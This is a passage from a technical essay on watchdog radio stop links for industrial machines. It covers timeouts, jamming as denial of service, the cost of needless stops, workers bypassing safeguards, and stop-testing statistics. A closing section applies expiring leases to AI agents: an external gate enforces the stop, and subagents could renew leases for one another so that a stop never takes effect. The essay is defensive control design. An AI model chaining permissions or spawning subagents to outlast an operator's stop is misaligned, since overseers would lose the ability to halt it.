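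The designer then has to decide how long a loss may last before the stop latches. One approach is to make this period shorter than the time somebody needs to reach the machine. If a fence keeps people 16 m from the route, a person walking at 1.6 m/s needs ten seconds to reach it, so resuming within five seconds leaves a reasonable margin. In an open aisle, somebody may already be beside the vehicle when it stops, so a time limit doesn't protect them. Resuming is then defensible only if on-board sensors detect people wherever the vehicle could hit them. The trucks in Western Australia did not detect the operators who were about to board.

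The warehouse standard has an exception for places where person detection is not active. According to TÜV Rheinland's *ISO 3691-4:2020 A Standard for Automated Guided Vehicles* (2021), a truck may restart automatically there only if there is more than 500 mm of free space on at least one side, or between the truck and a fixed object ahead, and a risk assessment finds the arrangement acceptable. Half a metre gives a person room to step aside from a slow warehouse truck, but would help little next to a haul truck.

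Automatic resumption must also not override a stop command from a button that somebody pressed and released during the gap. The remote station can include a running count of presses in every frame. If the count has changed when the signal returns, the base station latches the stop.

An attacker who jams in short bursts could make the machine stop and start repeatedly, so the base station should also latch the stop after a few resumptions in a row. The time limit should apply to any stop that can clear by itself, including one caused by losing another vehicle's signal. In both mining incidents, people had time to leave a cab or travel to a truck before anything moved, so a limit of a few seconds would have kept the trucks stopped.

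## Limiting needless stops and what people do about them

Each time the signal is lost, a site's machines stand idle for the length of the outage plus the time it takes to restart them safely. Attackers can cause these stops, and so does ordinary interference. If needless stops are frequent, some people on the site will try to get around the stop system.

### Jamming as a way to halt production

An outsider can stop work by jamming a heartbeat link, without entering the site, touching a machine or knowing the format of its frames. Computer security specialists call this denial of service, an attack that keeps people from using a system without taking control of it. CISA's *Radio Frequency Interference Best Practices Guidebook* (2020), from the US government's cybersecurity agency, classes jamming as denial of service. Trend Micro's *Attacks Against Industrial Radio Remote Controllers* demonstrates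 that sending stop commands repeatedly has the same effect.

*A game-theoretic analysis of DoS attacks on driverless vehicles* (Shah and Nagaraja, 2019) examines whether such attacks could disable a whole fleet. In its model, attackers blind the sensors of driverless delivery vehicles instead of jamming a stop link, but the consequence is similar. The vehicle makes an emergency stop and is out of service until somebody tows it away from the attacker and perhaps restarts it. The attackers choose which roads to wait on, and the vehicles choose their routes. In simulations based on real courier journeys, a few attack units could disrupt deliveries across an entire city, and choosing routes at random did little to help. Haul trucks would have even less chance of avoiding an attacker, because a pit may have only one ramp.

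Gaber, El Jazouli and colleagues (2021) reported in *Autonomous Haulage Systems in the Mining Industry* that driverless haulage in mines relied entirely on wireless communication, using standard Wi-Fi in bands open to everyone. Some mines have moved to private mobile networks, which a jammer can also block.

Radio interference reaches farther when the signal it disrupts is weaker. CISA (2023) describes a transmitter that accidentally disrupted some GPS receivers on the ground within about 50 nautical miles. GPS signals are very faint after travelling about 20,000 km from the satellites. A stop button 20 metres from its machine provides a far stronger signal, so the same transmitter would have to be much closer to block it. Anyone jamming a stop link therefore usually has to be near the site, and every transmission helps searchers find the source.

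A halt may last for hours. *Jamming Signals Criminal Activity in Intermodal Ports*, by Scott, reports that a GPS disruption in 2014 affected a major port on the US East Coast for more than seven hours. Two cranes that unload ships stopped because they had lost their position, and two others worked less well. The cranes lost a positioning signal rather than a heartbeat, but the harm likewise came from machines stopping when a signal was lost. According to RNT Foundation's *GPS Disruption Halts Ports, Endangers Ships* (2015), switching from automated to manual operation takes so long that a port is effectively shut. Scott suspects that the port was not the intended target. Car thieves, for example, put jammers in shipping containers to hide stolen cars from trackers.

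Ransomware, which locks computers until the victim pays, can halt a site for longer. Industrial Cyber's *Operations at Japan’s Port of Nagoya resume, after probable LockBit ransomware attack* describes a July 2023 attack that disrupted Japan's busiest cargo port for two and a half days.

| | Jamming a stop link | Ransomware | Sabotage on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | A transmitter and a place close enough to use it | A way into the site's computers | Getting past the fence and the staff |
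| Reach | Machines within range of the transmitter | Everything that depends on the affected computers, from any distance | The damaged machine, cable or power supply |
| Persistence | While the transmitter runs, plus the restart | Until staff restore the computers | Until somebody repairs the damage |

Jamming is thus probably the easiest way to cause a short halt, but an attacker who wants to keep a site closed for days has to keep a transmitter running without anyone finding it, so an extortionist would have good reason to prefer ransomware. The greater concern is jamming by someone who gains from a brief stop or doesn't know the machines are there.

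### What the stops cost

A site can estimate the cost of its needless stops with a simple product:

monthly cost = stops per month × machines affected × (outage + recovery time) × value of a machine-hour

The value of an hour of a machine's work is the hardest figure to find. Nokia (2022), which sells private mobile networks, reports that after an Australian mine with more than 50 driverless trucks installed one, each truck worked about 75 hours more a year and the mine earned an extra €50 million from 1.5 million tonnes of additional material. Fifty trucks would have gained 3,750 hours, which makes each hour worth about €13,300. This is an upper estimate because the mine had more than 50 trucks, the €50 million is revenue before costs, and Nokia has an interest in reporting a large gain.

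Suppose a mine runs 25 such trucks for 720 hours a month. Their heartbeat links have the same settings and losses as the warehouse vehicle's in the timing calculations, with *N* = 3 and 1% of frames lost at random. The nuisance-rate formula gives about 640 stops a month, each affecting one truck. The outages last less than a second, so nearly all the lost time is spent on recovery. As in the restart example, a controller with cameras needs one minute to check and reset a truck, and a person on site needs ten.

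Suppose somebody jams the whole fleet once, for ten minutes. All 25 trucks stop, and when the jamming ends they wait their turn for a reset. The average truck waits another 13 minutes if one controller resets them remotely, or 130 minutes if one person drives from truck to truck.

| | Truck-hours lost | Cost at €13,300 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| A month of random losses, remote reset | 10.7 | €142,000 |
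| A month of random losses, reset on site | 107 | €1.4 million |
| One ten-minute jamming episode, remote reset | 9.6 | €127,000 |
| One ten-minute jamming episode, one person on site | 58 | €776,000 |

With remote reset, a single jamming episode wastes nearly as many truck-hours as a month of random signal losses, and more than half of that lost time comes after the jamming ends. Even a one-second burst would waste 5.4 truck-hours if every truck latched its stop. Faster recovery can therefore save more time than shorter outages, as long as it doesn't weaken the check before the restart.

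Counting only the machines that lose their link can understate how many are affected. DMIRS found that the two haul trucks in the Western Australian near miss had stopped only because other vehicles nearby had lost communication. If each of the 640 stops also held up four neighbouring trucks for a minute, the monthly loss with remote reset would rise from 10.7 to 53 truck-hours.

The formula assumes that a site never makes up lost time. Pettersson and Raschperger (2024), in *Real life simulations in target environment*, tested a similar assumption by simulating an underground mine with six autonomous loaders, using routes and machine data from working mines. When network faults stopped the loaders for 96 seconds an hour, the mine lost 408 of 15,349 tonnes in a ten-hour shift, or 2.7% of production. This matched the share of time lost, so the loaders did not catch up. The simulated stops were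 evenly spaced and equally long, and real ones might interact with the traffic differently. A warehouse that is quiet at night could probably use that time to make up much of a short daytime stop.

### How needless stops weaken safety

When a safety device keeps interrupting people's work, they have a reason to defeat it. With a heartbeat link, they can lengthen the timeout, as one engineer wanted to do to keep the machine running through ten-second gaps in the signal. They can also bridge the receiver's output so that the machine runs without it, or they may leave the device alone but stop taking it seriously.

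The German accident insurers studied how often people defeat protective devices in metalworking companies. Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth (2006), in *Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines*, collected 940 questionnaires from safety experts and analysed 202 cases in detail. On average, the experts estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14% of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23%. DGUV's announcement of the results wrongly gave the combined 37% as a share of machines rather than devices. Most of the machines in question were recent models with the CE mark, the manufacturer's declaration that a product meets European rules.

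The reasons the researchers found for bypassing protective devices apply readily to a radio stop. DGUV's *Bypassing of protective devices on machinery* lists devices that slow the work considerably, managers who tolerate tampering, and operators who underestimate the added danger. According to DGUV, frequent machine faults also encourage tampering, and a bypass installed for a rare task may stay in place afterwards. A technician who bridges a receiver to move a crane out of a radio dead spot could easily forget to remove the bridge.

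DGUV's later survey, *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards*, gathered answers from 839 people, most of them safety professionals, between 2020 and 2022. Respondents estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2% of machines, permanently on 10% and temporarily on 17.2%. Finding and clearing faults was the most common occasion, named by 63.3% of respondents.

The fall from 37% to 27.2% does not show that the problem has shrunk, because the first survey counted devices in metalworking and the second counted machines in many industries. In the second survey, respondents from wood and metal companies put the figure at 39.6%. However, 57.3% of all respondents believed that defeating had become less common over the previous ten years. Both surveys rest on estimates, and the later one recruited through trade fairs, seminars and social media, so it may have attracted people already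 interested in the subject.

Where managers tolerated it, safeguards were defeated on an estimated 33% of machines, compared with 22.9% elsewhere. Accidents caused by defeated safeguards were also about twice as common there, at 36.8% against 17.9%. EUROGIP's *GERMANY* (2022) reports an estimate of about 10,000 injuries a year in Germany from defeated safeguards, some of them fatal.

These surveys concern guards, light barriers and similar equipment, so they are only indirect evidence about radio stops, but they suggest that inconvenience matters. In the later survey, 45.4% of respondents said that people often or permanently defeated movable guards, which a worker may have to open and close for every part. Only 14.9% said so of protective devices such as light barriers, and DGUV attributes the difference to these devices getting in the way less. If the same is true of radio stops, workers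 are probably more likely to defeat a heartbeat link that stops the machine every morning than one that stops it once a year.

Even occasional bypassing can disable a stop function for longer than hardware faults do. A stop function at the SIL 2 limit fails dangerously once in a million hours. With a yearly test, a fault remains hidden for six months on average, so the function is out of action about 0.4% of the time. If technicians bridge the receiver for one eight-hour shift a month, the function is out of action for a further 1.1% of the time, which is not included in any safety certificate.

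The most direct evidence from machines that stop when communication fails comes from that near miss, where DMIRS suggested that earlier faults may have desensitised the operators. The regulator also listed staff's ability to override functions meant as critical safety controls as one of the causes. A single incident can't establish how common such desensitisation is, but researchers have seen the same tendency with warning devices. A report in International Coal News on NIOSH's work describes how needless alarms lowered mine operators' confidence in their equipment.

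Someone also has to approach a stopped truck for every on-site reset, which would happen about 640 times a month at the mine in the cost example.

### Why the machine should still stop

One could argue from this evidence that machines should keep running through a lost signal, since stopping them leads people to defeat the protection altogether. Even with a three-second timeout, a working link is clearly safer than one that technicians have bridged.

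But somebody may press the button during any outage, and every machine set to keep running without a signal would fail to stop. Bypassing the emergency stop removes the protection only where people do it, and managers can look for it and forbid it. *Not so autonomous* notes that the driverless truck in the Christmas Creek collision was moving at low speed. A loaded truck that continued at full speed with no means of stopping it could do far more damage.

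Stopping on signal loss therefore remains the right default wherever people rely on the radio stop. Machines like the warehouse truck are an exception because their radio carries only transport orders and their scanners protect people without it. The evidence on bypassing is a good reason to treat frequent stops on all other machines as a safety defect. A site could set a limit in its risk assessment, for example one needless stop per machine per week, and investigate any machine that exceeds it. The truck fleet above, at about six per truck per week, would be far over that limit.

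### Reducing the stops and their effects

A site should first try the measures that leave the protection unchanged, and accept more machine movement after a lost signal only if those are not enough. Logging and a plan for finding interference support all of these measures and should be in place from the first day.

#### Fix the radio

Better reception removes the cause of needless stops, and with it the temptation to bypass the emergency stop. The usual measures for making a radio link more resistant to interference apply here, but the first place to look is usually on site, because CISA attributes most interference to an organisation's own equipment, often after someone has installed, upgraded or reconfigured something. Checking recent changes to the site's radios may therefore locate the fault sooner than searching outside.

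Nokia's mine reported 90% fewer unplanned stops after it changed networks, and Mining Digital (2021) reports a Komatsu study in which a similar change reduced communication errors per truck-hour. Both companies sell the equipment concerned, but a simple calculation also supports reducing signal losses. With *N* = 3 and independent losses, halving the loss rate would cut the example fleet's stops from 640 a month to about 80, without lengthening the timeout.

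#### Shrink the zone that stops

If a lost signal has to stop more than one machine, it should stop only those that could reach the danger. Suppose the 25 trucks work in five separate areas with five trucks each, and the ten-minute jamming affects only one. The mine then loses 1.1 truck-hours instead of 9.6, because fewer trucks stop and each waits less time for its reset.

In Pettersson and Raschperger's simulation, a boulder blocked one loading point an hour into a ten-hour shift. The mine took four minutes to redraw its safety zones so that staff could enter that tunnel, and the other five loaders went back to work. The closure reduced output by about 3,000 tonnes. At the loaders' normal rates, keeping all six stopped for the rest of the shift would have reduced it by about 17,200 tonnes. When the mine sent a remote-controlled rock breaker instead of people, it lost 110 tonnes.

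A smaller zone is safe only if nothing can cross its boundary during the outage. A manned vehicle that has stopped reporting its position can travel a kilometre in one minute at 60 km/h, so a line on a control-room map is not enough. The mine needs to put gates or physical barriers between areas, or enlarge the stopped zone while the vehicle is missing.

#### Slow down before stopping

When a machine loses the signal, it can slow down first and then stop if the signal doesn't return. The warehouse vehicle again drives at 2 m/s and brakes at 2 m/s². The figures leave out processing time.

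| Response to a lost signal | Distance until standstill | Time until standstill | Outage it can survive without stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after 300 ms | 1.6 m | 1.3 s | up to 0.3 s |
| Slow to 0.5 m/s after 300 ms, stop after 2 s | 2.1 m | 2.3 s | up to 2 s |
| Keep full speed, stop after 2 s | 5.0 m | 3.0 s | up to 2 s |

The staged response adds only half a metre to the stopping distance of an immediate stop, because the vehicle starts braking at the same moment in both cases. The vehicle would also keep moving through nearly all the handovers that Beuster and colleagues measured at usable signal strength, though it would slow down at each one.

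A person who presses the button during an outage waits a second longer for the vehicle to stop. At 0.5 m/s it can push somebody against a rack in that time, so the designer needs a scanner or enough free space to justify the creeping stage. The speed limit and both timers have to be as reliable as the stop. If ordinary software controls the slowdown and fails, the vehicle may still be at full speed after two seconds, and the distance will be 5 metres. For machines covered by the Machinery Regulation's rule on validation signals, the second timer is the specified time that the manufacturer has to justify.

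#### Log every passive stop with its cause

The base station or a recorder next to it should store the following for each passive stop:

- the time and the machine's position;
- the strength of the last valid frames and the power in the channel;
- the number of frames that failed the error check;
- the remote station's last reported battery level;
- which other machines lost their signal at the same time;
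- who reset the machine, how long it took and what they found.

With these entries, a site can tell a flat battery from a crowded channel and put measured values into the cost formula. In slides on mine cybersecurity, Holmes Safety Association (2022) advises sites to monitor their wireless devices and communications and to forward the logs. An outage may cut off the machine that holds the record, so the recorder should store its entries and forward them when the link returns.

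A log can also help detect bypassing. If one truck records no passive stops for a month while others on the same route record dozens, its receiver may be excellent, or somebody may have bridged it. When DGUV's later survey asked what would prevent people from defeating safeguards, 72.4% of respondents chose intelligent safeguards, which include controls that detect tampering, and 66.9% chose a clear commitment by management. Both are needed, because a manager who sees unusually few stops in a log and does nothing has in effect approved any bypass.

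#### Plan how to find the interference

If a seven-hour disruption like the port's had jammed the 25 trucks, the mine would have lost about 180 truck-hours with remote reset, or €2.4 million at the upper estimate. Scott points to how long it took to find and disable the source at the port, and a site can prepare for that delay.

CISA organises its advice into five steps: recognise, respond, report, resolve and build resilience. Signs of interference include radios failing in places that normally have coverage, devices on several bands failing together, and reception improving a short distance away. In the United States, staff should report interference to the Federal Communications Commission, the radio regulator. A site should keep the contact details and a hand-held receiver where the night shift can find them.

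Scott recalls an old rule that finding a stationary source of interference requires a moving receiver, and finding a moving source requires a stationary one. A patrol vehicle can locate a fixed transmitter by measuring signal strength around the site. For jammers in passing trucks, a receiver at the gate is better because every vehicle has to pass it. RNT Foundation's *The LA / Long Beach Port GPS Jamming Story* describes such monitoring at container terminals in California. The company UHU Technologies placed receivers about two miles apart, found persistent interference that affected important equipment, and then monitored one terminal's entrance more closely. Its cases included several deliberate jammers and one accidental source.

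The plan should also cover what to do with the machines during the search. Drivers can take over some haul trucks from the cab if the mine first removes those trucks from autonomous control and the drivers have a working radio of another kind. Preparing a port crane or a cabless warehouse truck for manual work may take longer than finding the transmitter, so it may be better to leave the machine where it stopped.

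## Testing the response to a lost signal

An assessor has to know how a machine will respond to a lost signal before people rely on the stop, and logs show only how it responded to past outages. Switching off the remote station and watching the machine halt shows that a passive stop exists, but not how long it takes with a full load on a slope or what happens when the signal returns.

IEC's draft lists checks for both the maker of the radio units and the company that builds them into a machine. *Principles of testing and certification of wireless control equipment* (2020), from the German test body DGUV Test, covers the radio units and normally asks for at least two prototypes. In one test, testers drop a working remote station at least a metre. Afterwards, either the system must be in a safe state that lasts until a user acts, or the station must be too damaged to work. A broken station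 can pass because the machine stops when it loses the signal. The plan below is for the finished machine.

### Removing the signal lawfully

An assessor in the United States can't just switch on a jammer, because the ban on jamming covers business premises too (FCC, 2020). In the United Kingdom, deliberate interference can bring up to two years in prison, according to Ofcom's *Rules on using radio equipment* (2023). But Ofcom sometimes licenses people to interfere with their own equipment to test its resilience, provided the test is remote, shielded or weak enough to affect nobody outside it. MLex's *UK considers banning radio jammers, consults on proposals* (2026) reports that the UK government wants to ban the devices themselves because intent to interfere is hard to prove.

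In the US, eCFR's *Marketing of Radio-frequency Devices* lets people experiment with unapproved radio devices inside a fully enclosed shielded chamber. An assessor shouldn't read this exception to equipment approval as permission to jam. It is safer to feed the interfering signal into the receiver through a cable, as Sunderman and colleagues did in their mining tests, and to ask the regulator before radiating anything.

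Most trials need no interfering signal, because the timer responds only to missing frames.

| Method | What it imitates | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Take the battery out of the remote station | A dead battery, or jamming that blocks every frame | Don't use the off switch, which may send a stop frame first |
| Disconnect the base station's antenna | Near-total loss of reception | Check that no frames get through at short range |
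| Put attenuators in a cable between the two stations | An operator walking out of range | Weaken the signal in small steps |
| Close the remote station in a shielded box | An operator behind steel | Measure how much signal leaks out |
| Drop or delay frames with software in the wired network | Congestion and partial loss | Test the radio separately |

ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Implementing Communications Impairments on A-UGV Systems* (2021), a procedure for driverless vehicles, favours the software method because radio conditions are hard to repeat exactly. It also warns that removing an antenna can damage equipment. The assessor should replace a transmitter's antenna with a dummy load, a resistor that absorbs the transmitter's power.

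### Timing the stop

ASTM International recommends trying each impairment on a stationary vehicle first, in case it causes unexpected movement. The vehicle then does its task with a working link, as a baseline, and repeats it with the impairment. Whoever orders the test must define the expected behaviour beforehand, so that nobody can excuse a different result. During all moving trials, people should stay out of the area, and the assessor needs a way to stop the vehicle without using the link under test.

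The main trials combine full speed, full load and the steepest slope on which the machine will work. The warehouse vehicle from the timing calculations brakes from 2 m/s in 1 metre on a level floor. On a 5% downhill slope, gravity reduces its deceleration by about a quarter, so it needs 1.3 metres to stop. A heavier load increases the distance further if the braking force stays the same.

The test should measure the time from the last valid frame until the machine stops moving. DGUV Test measures from the interruption to the stop command, which suits a radio unit on a bench but leaves out braking time. It can also start timing too late. If frames arrive every 100 ms and the assessor cuts the link just before one is due, timing from the cut misses nearly 100 ms, or 20 cm of travel at full speed. A recorder that logs accepted frames and the machine's movement on the same clock avoids this.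 It should measure movement relative to the ground, because the machine can slide with its wheels locked.

A random-number generator should choose when to cut the signal in each trial. People tend to choose convenient moments, such as when the machine is driving down a straight aisle, and may never cut the signal during a turn or while a load is half raised. The assessor can add trials at moments listed as dangerous in the risk assessment, but should count them separately.

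### Cases that a clean cut misses

#### Partial loss

A weak link can be more dangerous than a lost one. In *A Test Method for Measuring Response Robot Performance Under Attenuated Radio Conditions* (Kimble, Candell and Saidi, 2019), an operator flew drones with the controller inside a box while researchers added layers of signal-absorbing foam to the box. One drone crashed before it lost contact completely, which a test that only cut the link would have missed. The crash is listed at 36 decibels of weakening in the paper's text but at 72 in its results table. Every 10 decibels cuts the signal's power to a tenth. At 110 decibels, the drone no longer responded at all.

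Each layer of foam added nearly 40 decibels of attenuation, so the researchers couldn't locate the failure point more precisely than that. Attenuators adjustable in steps of one or two decibels could narrow it down further. At each step near the limit of reception, the assessor should press the stop button as well as watch for nuisance stops. The assessor should also test the link with only every second frame getting through. The example vehicle should keep running, because its 300 ms timer never expires, and pressing the button should still stop it on time.

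#### Rapid loss and recovery

Interrupting the signal for slightly less and slightly more than the timeout, such as 280 and 320 ms, tests the timer's accuracy. Repeating these gaps dozens of times can reveal a machine that creeps forward between stops, or a recorder that fills up and loses its earliest entries. The assessor should also press and release the button during a gap shorter than the timeout. If the design is meant to remember a press, the machine must stop when the next frame arrives.

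#### Loss or recovery during a stop

If the link fails while the machine is already braking after a button press, the passive stop must not interrupt or restart the braking. Tests also need to cover a signal that returns halfway through a passive stop, when the first good frame must not release the brakes.

#### Handover and stored commands

The assessor should cut the link just before, during and just after each switch between access points on the machine's route. The assessor can also check that the machine ignores late commands by sending a movement command, holding it in the wired network until the machine has stopped, and then releasing it.

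#### An outage longer than the batteries

BHP's ore train stood still for an hour before its brakes released, so a ten-minute test would have found nothing wrong. The machine should stand on its steepest slope, fully loaded and securely chocked, until every battery is empty and every timer has run out. The assessor can start with nearly flat batteries to save time, but must let the timers run in full. The test should then continue as power and signal return.

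### What counts as a pass

The machine passes only if every trial meets all four criteria:

- The time from the last valid frame to standstill never exceeds the maximum in the risk assessment.
- The stop stays latched until a person resets it.
- Nothing moves when the signal or the power returns.
- The log records the stop and names its cause as closely as the base station could know it.

The maximum allowed time has to come from the time budget, not from the trials. For the example vehicle on a level floor, it is 1.35 seconds, including braking, so a single stop of 1.5 seconds is a failure even if the average is 1.2 seconds. Some machines also have a legal or technical limit. For example, DGUV Test allows a crane's wireless control at most 550 ms to respond to a shutdown command.

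In DGUV Test's method for testing recovery, the tester moves each control out of neutral in turn, holds it there, and interrupts the radio link. When the link returns, nothing may move until the tester gives a new command from neutral. The tester repeats this with power cuts to both stations. If the design allows automatic resumption after brief losses, the second and third criteria apply only to losses longer than the agreed limit, and the assessor needs separate trials on either side of that limit.

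The log doesn't always show whether the signal was lost because of a dead battery or because the remote station was out of range. "Signal lost, channel quiet" is an acceptable entry in both cases, but not for a trial with strong interference.

### What a run of successes proves

Suppose the stop fails in a share *q* of trials. The chance that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *q*)^*n*. The 95% upper bound is the value of *q* at which this chance falls to 5%:

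*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Trials, all successful | Failure probability could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The twelve trials of the humanoid robot are therefore compatible with a stop that fails more than one time in five. For large *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this approximation to surgeons who reported more than 30 operations without complications. Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) wrote that an event that did not occur among *n* patients could quite possibly occur three times among another *n*. Likewise, an assessor who has seen 300 good stops should not be surprised by three failures in the next 300.

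At five minutes each, 300 trials take 25 hours, which is practical for most machines. The bound applies only to the mix of conditions the trials sampled. Suppose the stop always fails during one phase that takes up 2% of the work cycle. Twelve trials at random times would miss that phase 78% of the time, while 300 would miss it only 0.2% of the time. If the assessor always cut the link at the same point elsewhere in the cycle, no number of trials would find the fault.

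Dividing the trials among several conditions weakens the result for each one. With 100 trials at each of three loads, the bound for any one load is 3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding such bounds together overstates the total risk, because each is already pessimistic.

If a trial fails, the manufacturer has to find and correct the cause, and the count of successful trials restarts at zero because the earlier successes came from a different design.

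### Why a safety rating also needs analysis

A manufacturer would need to run machines for about three million hours without a failure to demonstrate the SIL 2 limit of one dangerous failure in a million hours. That would take 342 years with one machine. It would take nearly three and a half years with a hundred machines, and someone would have to keep testing their stops, because a failed stop function otherwise goes unnoticed. SIL 3 and PL e would take ten times as long.

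In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli consider a more extreme case, a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Even with 10,000 copies being tested at once, the first failure would take an average of 114 years to occur.

The 300 trials can't fill this gap because they all use one machine over a few days. They are good evidence about its design, but they test only one set of parts at one age, and a relay whose contacts will weld together after four years would still pass every trial in the first week.

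Analysis works from the parts upwards. The analyst lists how each part can fail, takes its failure rate from test or field data, and works out which failures disable the stop and which the electronics detect. Take a receiver with two channels, each of which suffers an undetected dangerous failure once in a million hours, and a full test every year, or 8,760 hours. The rate at which both fail independently between tests is about

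(10⁻⁶)² × 8,760 ≈ 9 × 10⁻⁹ per hour

If 2% of failures disable both channels at once, for example through water or a voltage surge, they add 2 × 10⁻⁸ per hour to the failure rate. The total is then about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit for SIL 3, but no practical test of the finished machine could confirm a rate that low.

Most of that total comes from the 2%, which is a judgement, so an assessor should question it more closely than the rest. Analysis also misses any failure that nobody thought to list. Fault injection can check some of the analysis's assumptions. For example, if the assessor bridges one relay's contacts to imitate a weld, the other channel should still stop the machine, and the receiver should prevent a restart.

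Software needs a different argument because it doesn't wear out. Its faults are present from the start and cause failures only when certain inputs trigger them. Butler and Finelli show that fast testing can help if a program normally receives inputs slowly. A computer that replayed frames a thousand times faster than the radio delivers them could test a simple frame check on three million hours of traffic in 125 days. This might support a claim at SIL 2, provided the replayed frames resembled real ones, including the damaged ones. For larger programs, Littlewood is probably right, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, that only relatively modest levels of reliability can be justified scientifically. That is another reason to keep the timer and the frame check small and separate from the machine's ordinary software.

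### How long to count nuisance stops

Nuisance stops are frequent enough to measure directly. The machine does its normal work with the final timeout set and the site's other radios running, and the assessor divides the number of needless stops by the machine time. The uncertainty in the count is roughly its square root. For example, 16 stops in eight machine-weeks give a rate of two per week, with an uncertainty of about half a stop per week.

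Showing that a machine stays below a limit takes longer. Take the limit suggested earlier, one needless stop per machine per week, and assume that stops occur independently at a constant rate. With no stops, the 95% upper bound is 3 divided by the length of the trial, so three machine-weeks without a stop are enough. But this is a harsh test. A machine that really stops once every two weeks, half the limit, would get through three weeks without a stop only 22% of the time. A longer trial that allows some stops treats good machines more fairly:

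| Needless stops allowed | Machine-weeks needed | Chance that a machine at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 22% |
| 2 | 6.3 | 39% |
| 5 | 10.5 | 57% |
| 10 | 17.0 | 76% |

The assessor has to choose a row before the trial begins, because extending a trial until the results look good makes the 95% figure meaningless. A poor link is quick to detect. The example vehicle with *N* = 3 and 1% random losses would stop about 18 times in three weeks of continuous running.

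Ten machines can complete 17 machine-weeks in 12 days, but their stops may not be independent. If one failed access point stops all ten, the assessor should record ten stops for the cost estimate but one event for the statistics. A 12-day trial may also miss the month-end rush, when more trucks and scanners share the channel. The site should run the trial for at least one full cycle of its work and repeat it after any major change to its radios or layout.

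## Applying expiring permission to AI systems

A heartbeat gives a machine permission to run for a fraction of a second at a time. Programmers call the software equivalent a lease, which is permission to act that expires at a set time unless somebody renews it. An operator can stop a program that no longer responds, or that the network can't reach, by letting its lease expire.

### Leases for shared files

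*Leases* (Gray and Cheriton, 1989) proposed the mechanism for computers that share files. Each workstation keeps copies of files from a central server, and a copy becomes outdated when somebody changes the original. A lease guarantees that a file will stay unchanged for a short term, such as ten seconds, unless the workstation approves a change. During that term, the workstation can use its copy without checking with the server. When somebody wants to change the file, the server asks every leaseholder for approval. If a leaseholder has crashed or lost its connection, the server waits until the lease expires and then makes the change.

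Choosing a lease's term is like choosing a watchdog timeout. A longer lease saves messages but lengthens the wait when a workstation stops responding. For the file traffic that Gray and Cheriton recorded, a ten-second lease cut the messages for checking copies by 90%, compared with a check at every use. The server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired, so a longer term would have saved little more.

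Leases also depend on clocks. If the workstation's clock runs slow or the server's runs fast, the workstation may go on using its copy after the server has changed the original. The opposite errors cause only extra messages. A server that restarts after a crash may have lost its list of leases. The simplest remedy is for the server to save the longest term it has granted and, after a restart, wait that long before allowing any change. A restarted control program for AI agents would have to wait in the same way before treating the agents as stopped.

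### An agent that needs a lease to act

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses actions, such as running code or changing a database, and other software carries them out. A lease could control it as follows:

1. An issuer, a small program under the operator's control, reads the state of the operator's stop button. If nobody has pressed it, the issuer signs a lease that names the agent, the actions it may take and an expiry time.
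2. The agent attaches the lease to every action it requests.
3. A gate in front of each tool checks the signature, the permitted actions and the expiry time, using its own clock. If any check fails, the gate rejects the request.
4. The issuer repeats the first step before the lease expires, for example every 20 seconds for a 60-second lease.

The gate has to run outside the model and the program that operates it, just as a robot's watchdog belongs outside the robot's ordinary software. A gate that checks only the lease still works even if the model misunderstands an instruction to stop or follows a contrary instruction hidden in a web page it has read.

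Nobody could renew such a lease by hand, because it would take 4,320 renewals a day. The issuer must renew it automatically and check the stop button before each renewal. Otherwise the lease shows only that the issuer is running, like a heartbeat that omits the button's state.

### How long a stop can take

Suppose the operator presses the stop button just after the issuer has signed a 60-second lease. The issuer signs no more leases, but the gate accepts this one until it expires. If the gate's clock is one second slow, that takes 61 seconds. At the last moment the agent may start an action that nobody can safely interrupt, such as a 30-second change to a database. The bound is therefore

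time to a complete stop ≤ lease length + clock error + longest uninterruptible action

60 s + 1 s + 30 s = 91 s

The lease length corresponds to the timeout that limits how long jamming can delay a machine's stop, and the final action corresponds to the braking distance. Transit time does not add to the delay, because the lease starts running when the issuer signs it.

If an agent performs long actions, shortening the lease makes little difference:

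| Lease | Clock error | Longest uninterruptible action | Complete stop within |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 s | 1 s | 30 s | 91 s |
| 10 s | 1 s | 30 s | 41 s |
| 60 s | 1 s | 10 minutes | 11 minutes 1 s |
| 10 s | 1 s | 10 minutes | 10 minutes 11 s |

The gate could instead refuse to start any action that won't finish before the lease expires. The agent would then stop completely within 61 seconds, if the gate's estimates of duration are right. But the agent couldn't run a ten-minute software installation on a 60-second lease, so the operator would have to grant a longer lease for that one action.

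An agent can also do a great deal before its permission expires. In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) calculates that at 100 calls a second, a 60-second delay in revoking permission allows about 6,000 unauthorised calls to other software. On a large cloud service, the figure approaches 600,000. A lease can limit this by including a budget, such as 50 calls, and expiring when either the time or the budget runs out.

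The operator may also want to settle in advance who is responsible for what the agent does after the stop request. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes contracts for this. The document that revokes the agent's authority would determine the legal status of anything the agent attempted afterwards, whichever technical control stopped it.

### Subagents and network splits

Agents often start subagents to share the work. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which someone terminates a supervisor agent but its subagents keep running unnoticed. The framework recommends passing the interruption down to the subagents, but that message can get lost. With leases, the subagents stop without a message, provided that none of their leases outlasts the parent's.

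Without that rule, the operator may be unable to stop the agents at all. Suppose the operator stops renewing the main agent's 60-second lease. Just before it expires, the main agent gives a subagent a new 60-second lease, and a minute later the subagent does the same for a subagent of its own. Each new generation adds a minute, and this can continue indefinitely. Under the rule, an agent with 12 seconds left can grant at most 12 seconds, so every lease in the group expires within the original minute. The bound of 91 seconds then applies to the whole group, provided that no subagent's action takes longer than 30 seconds.

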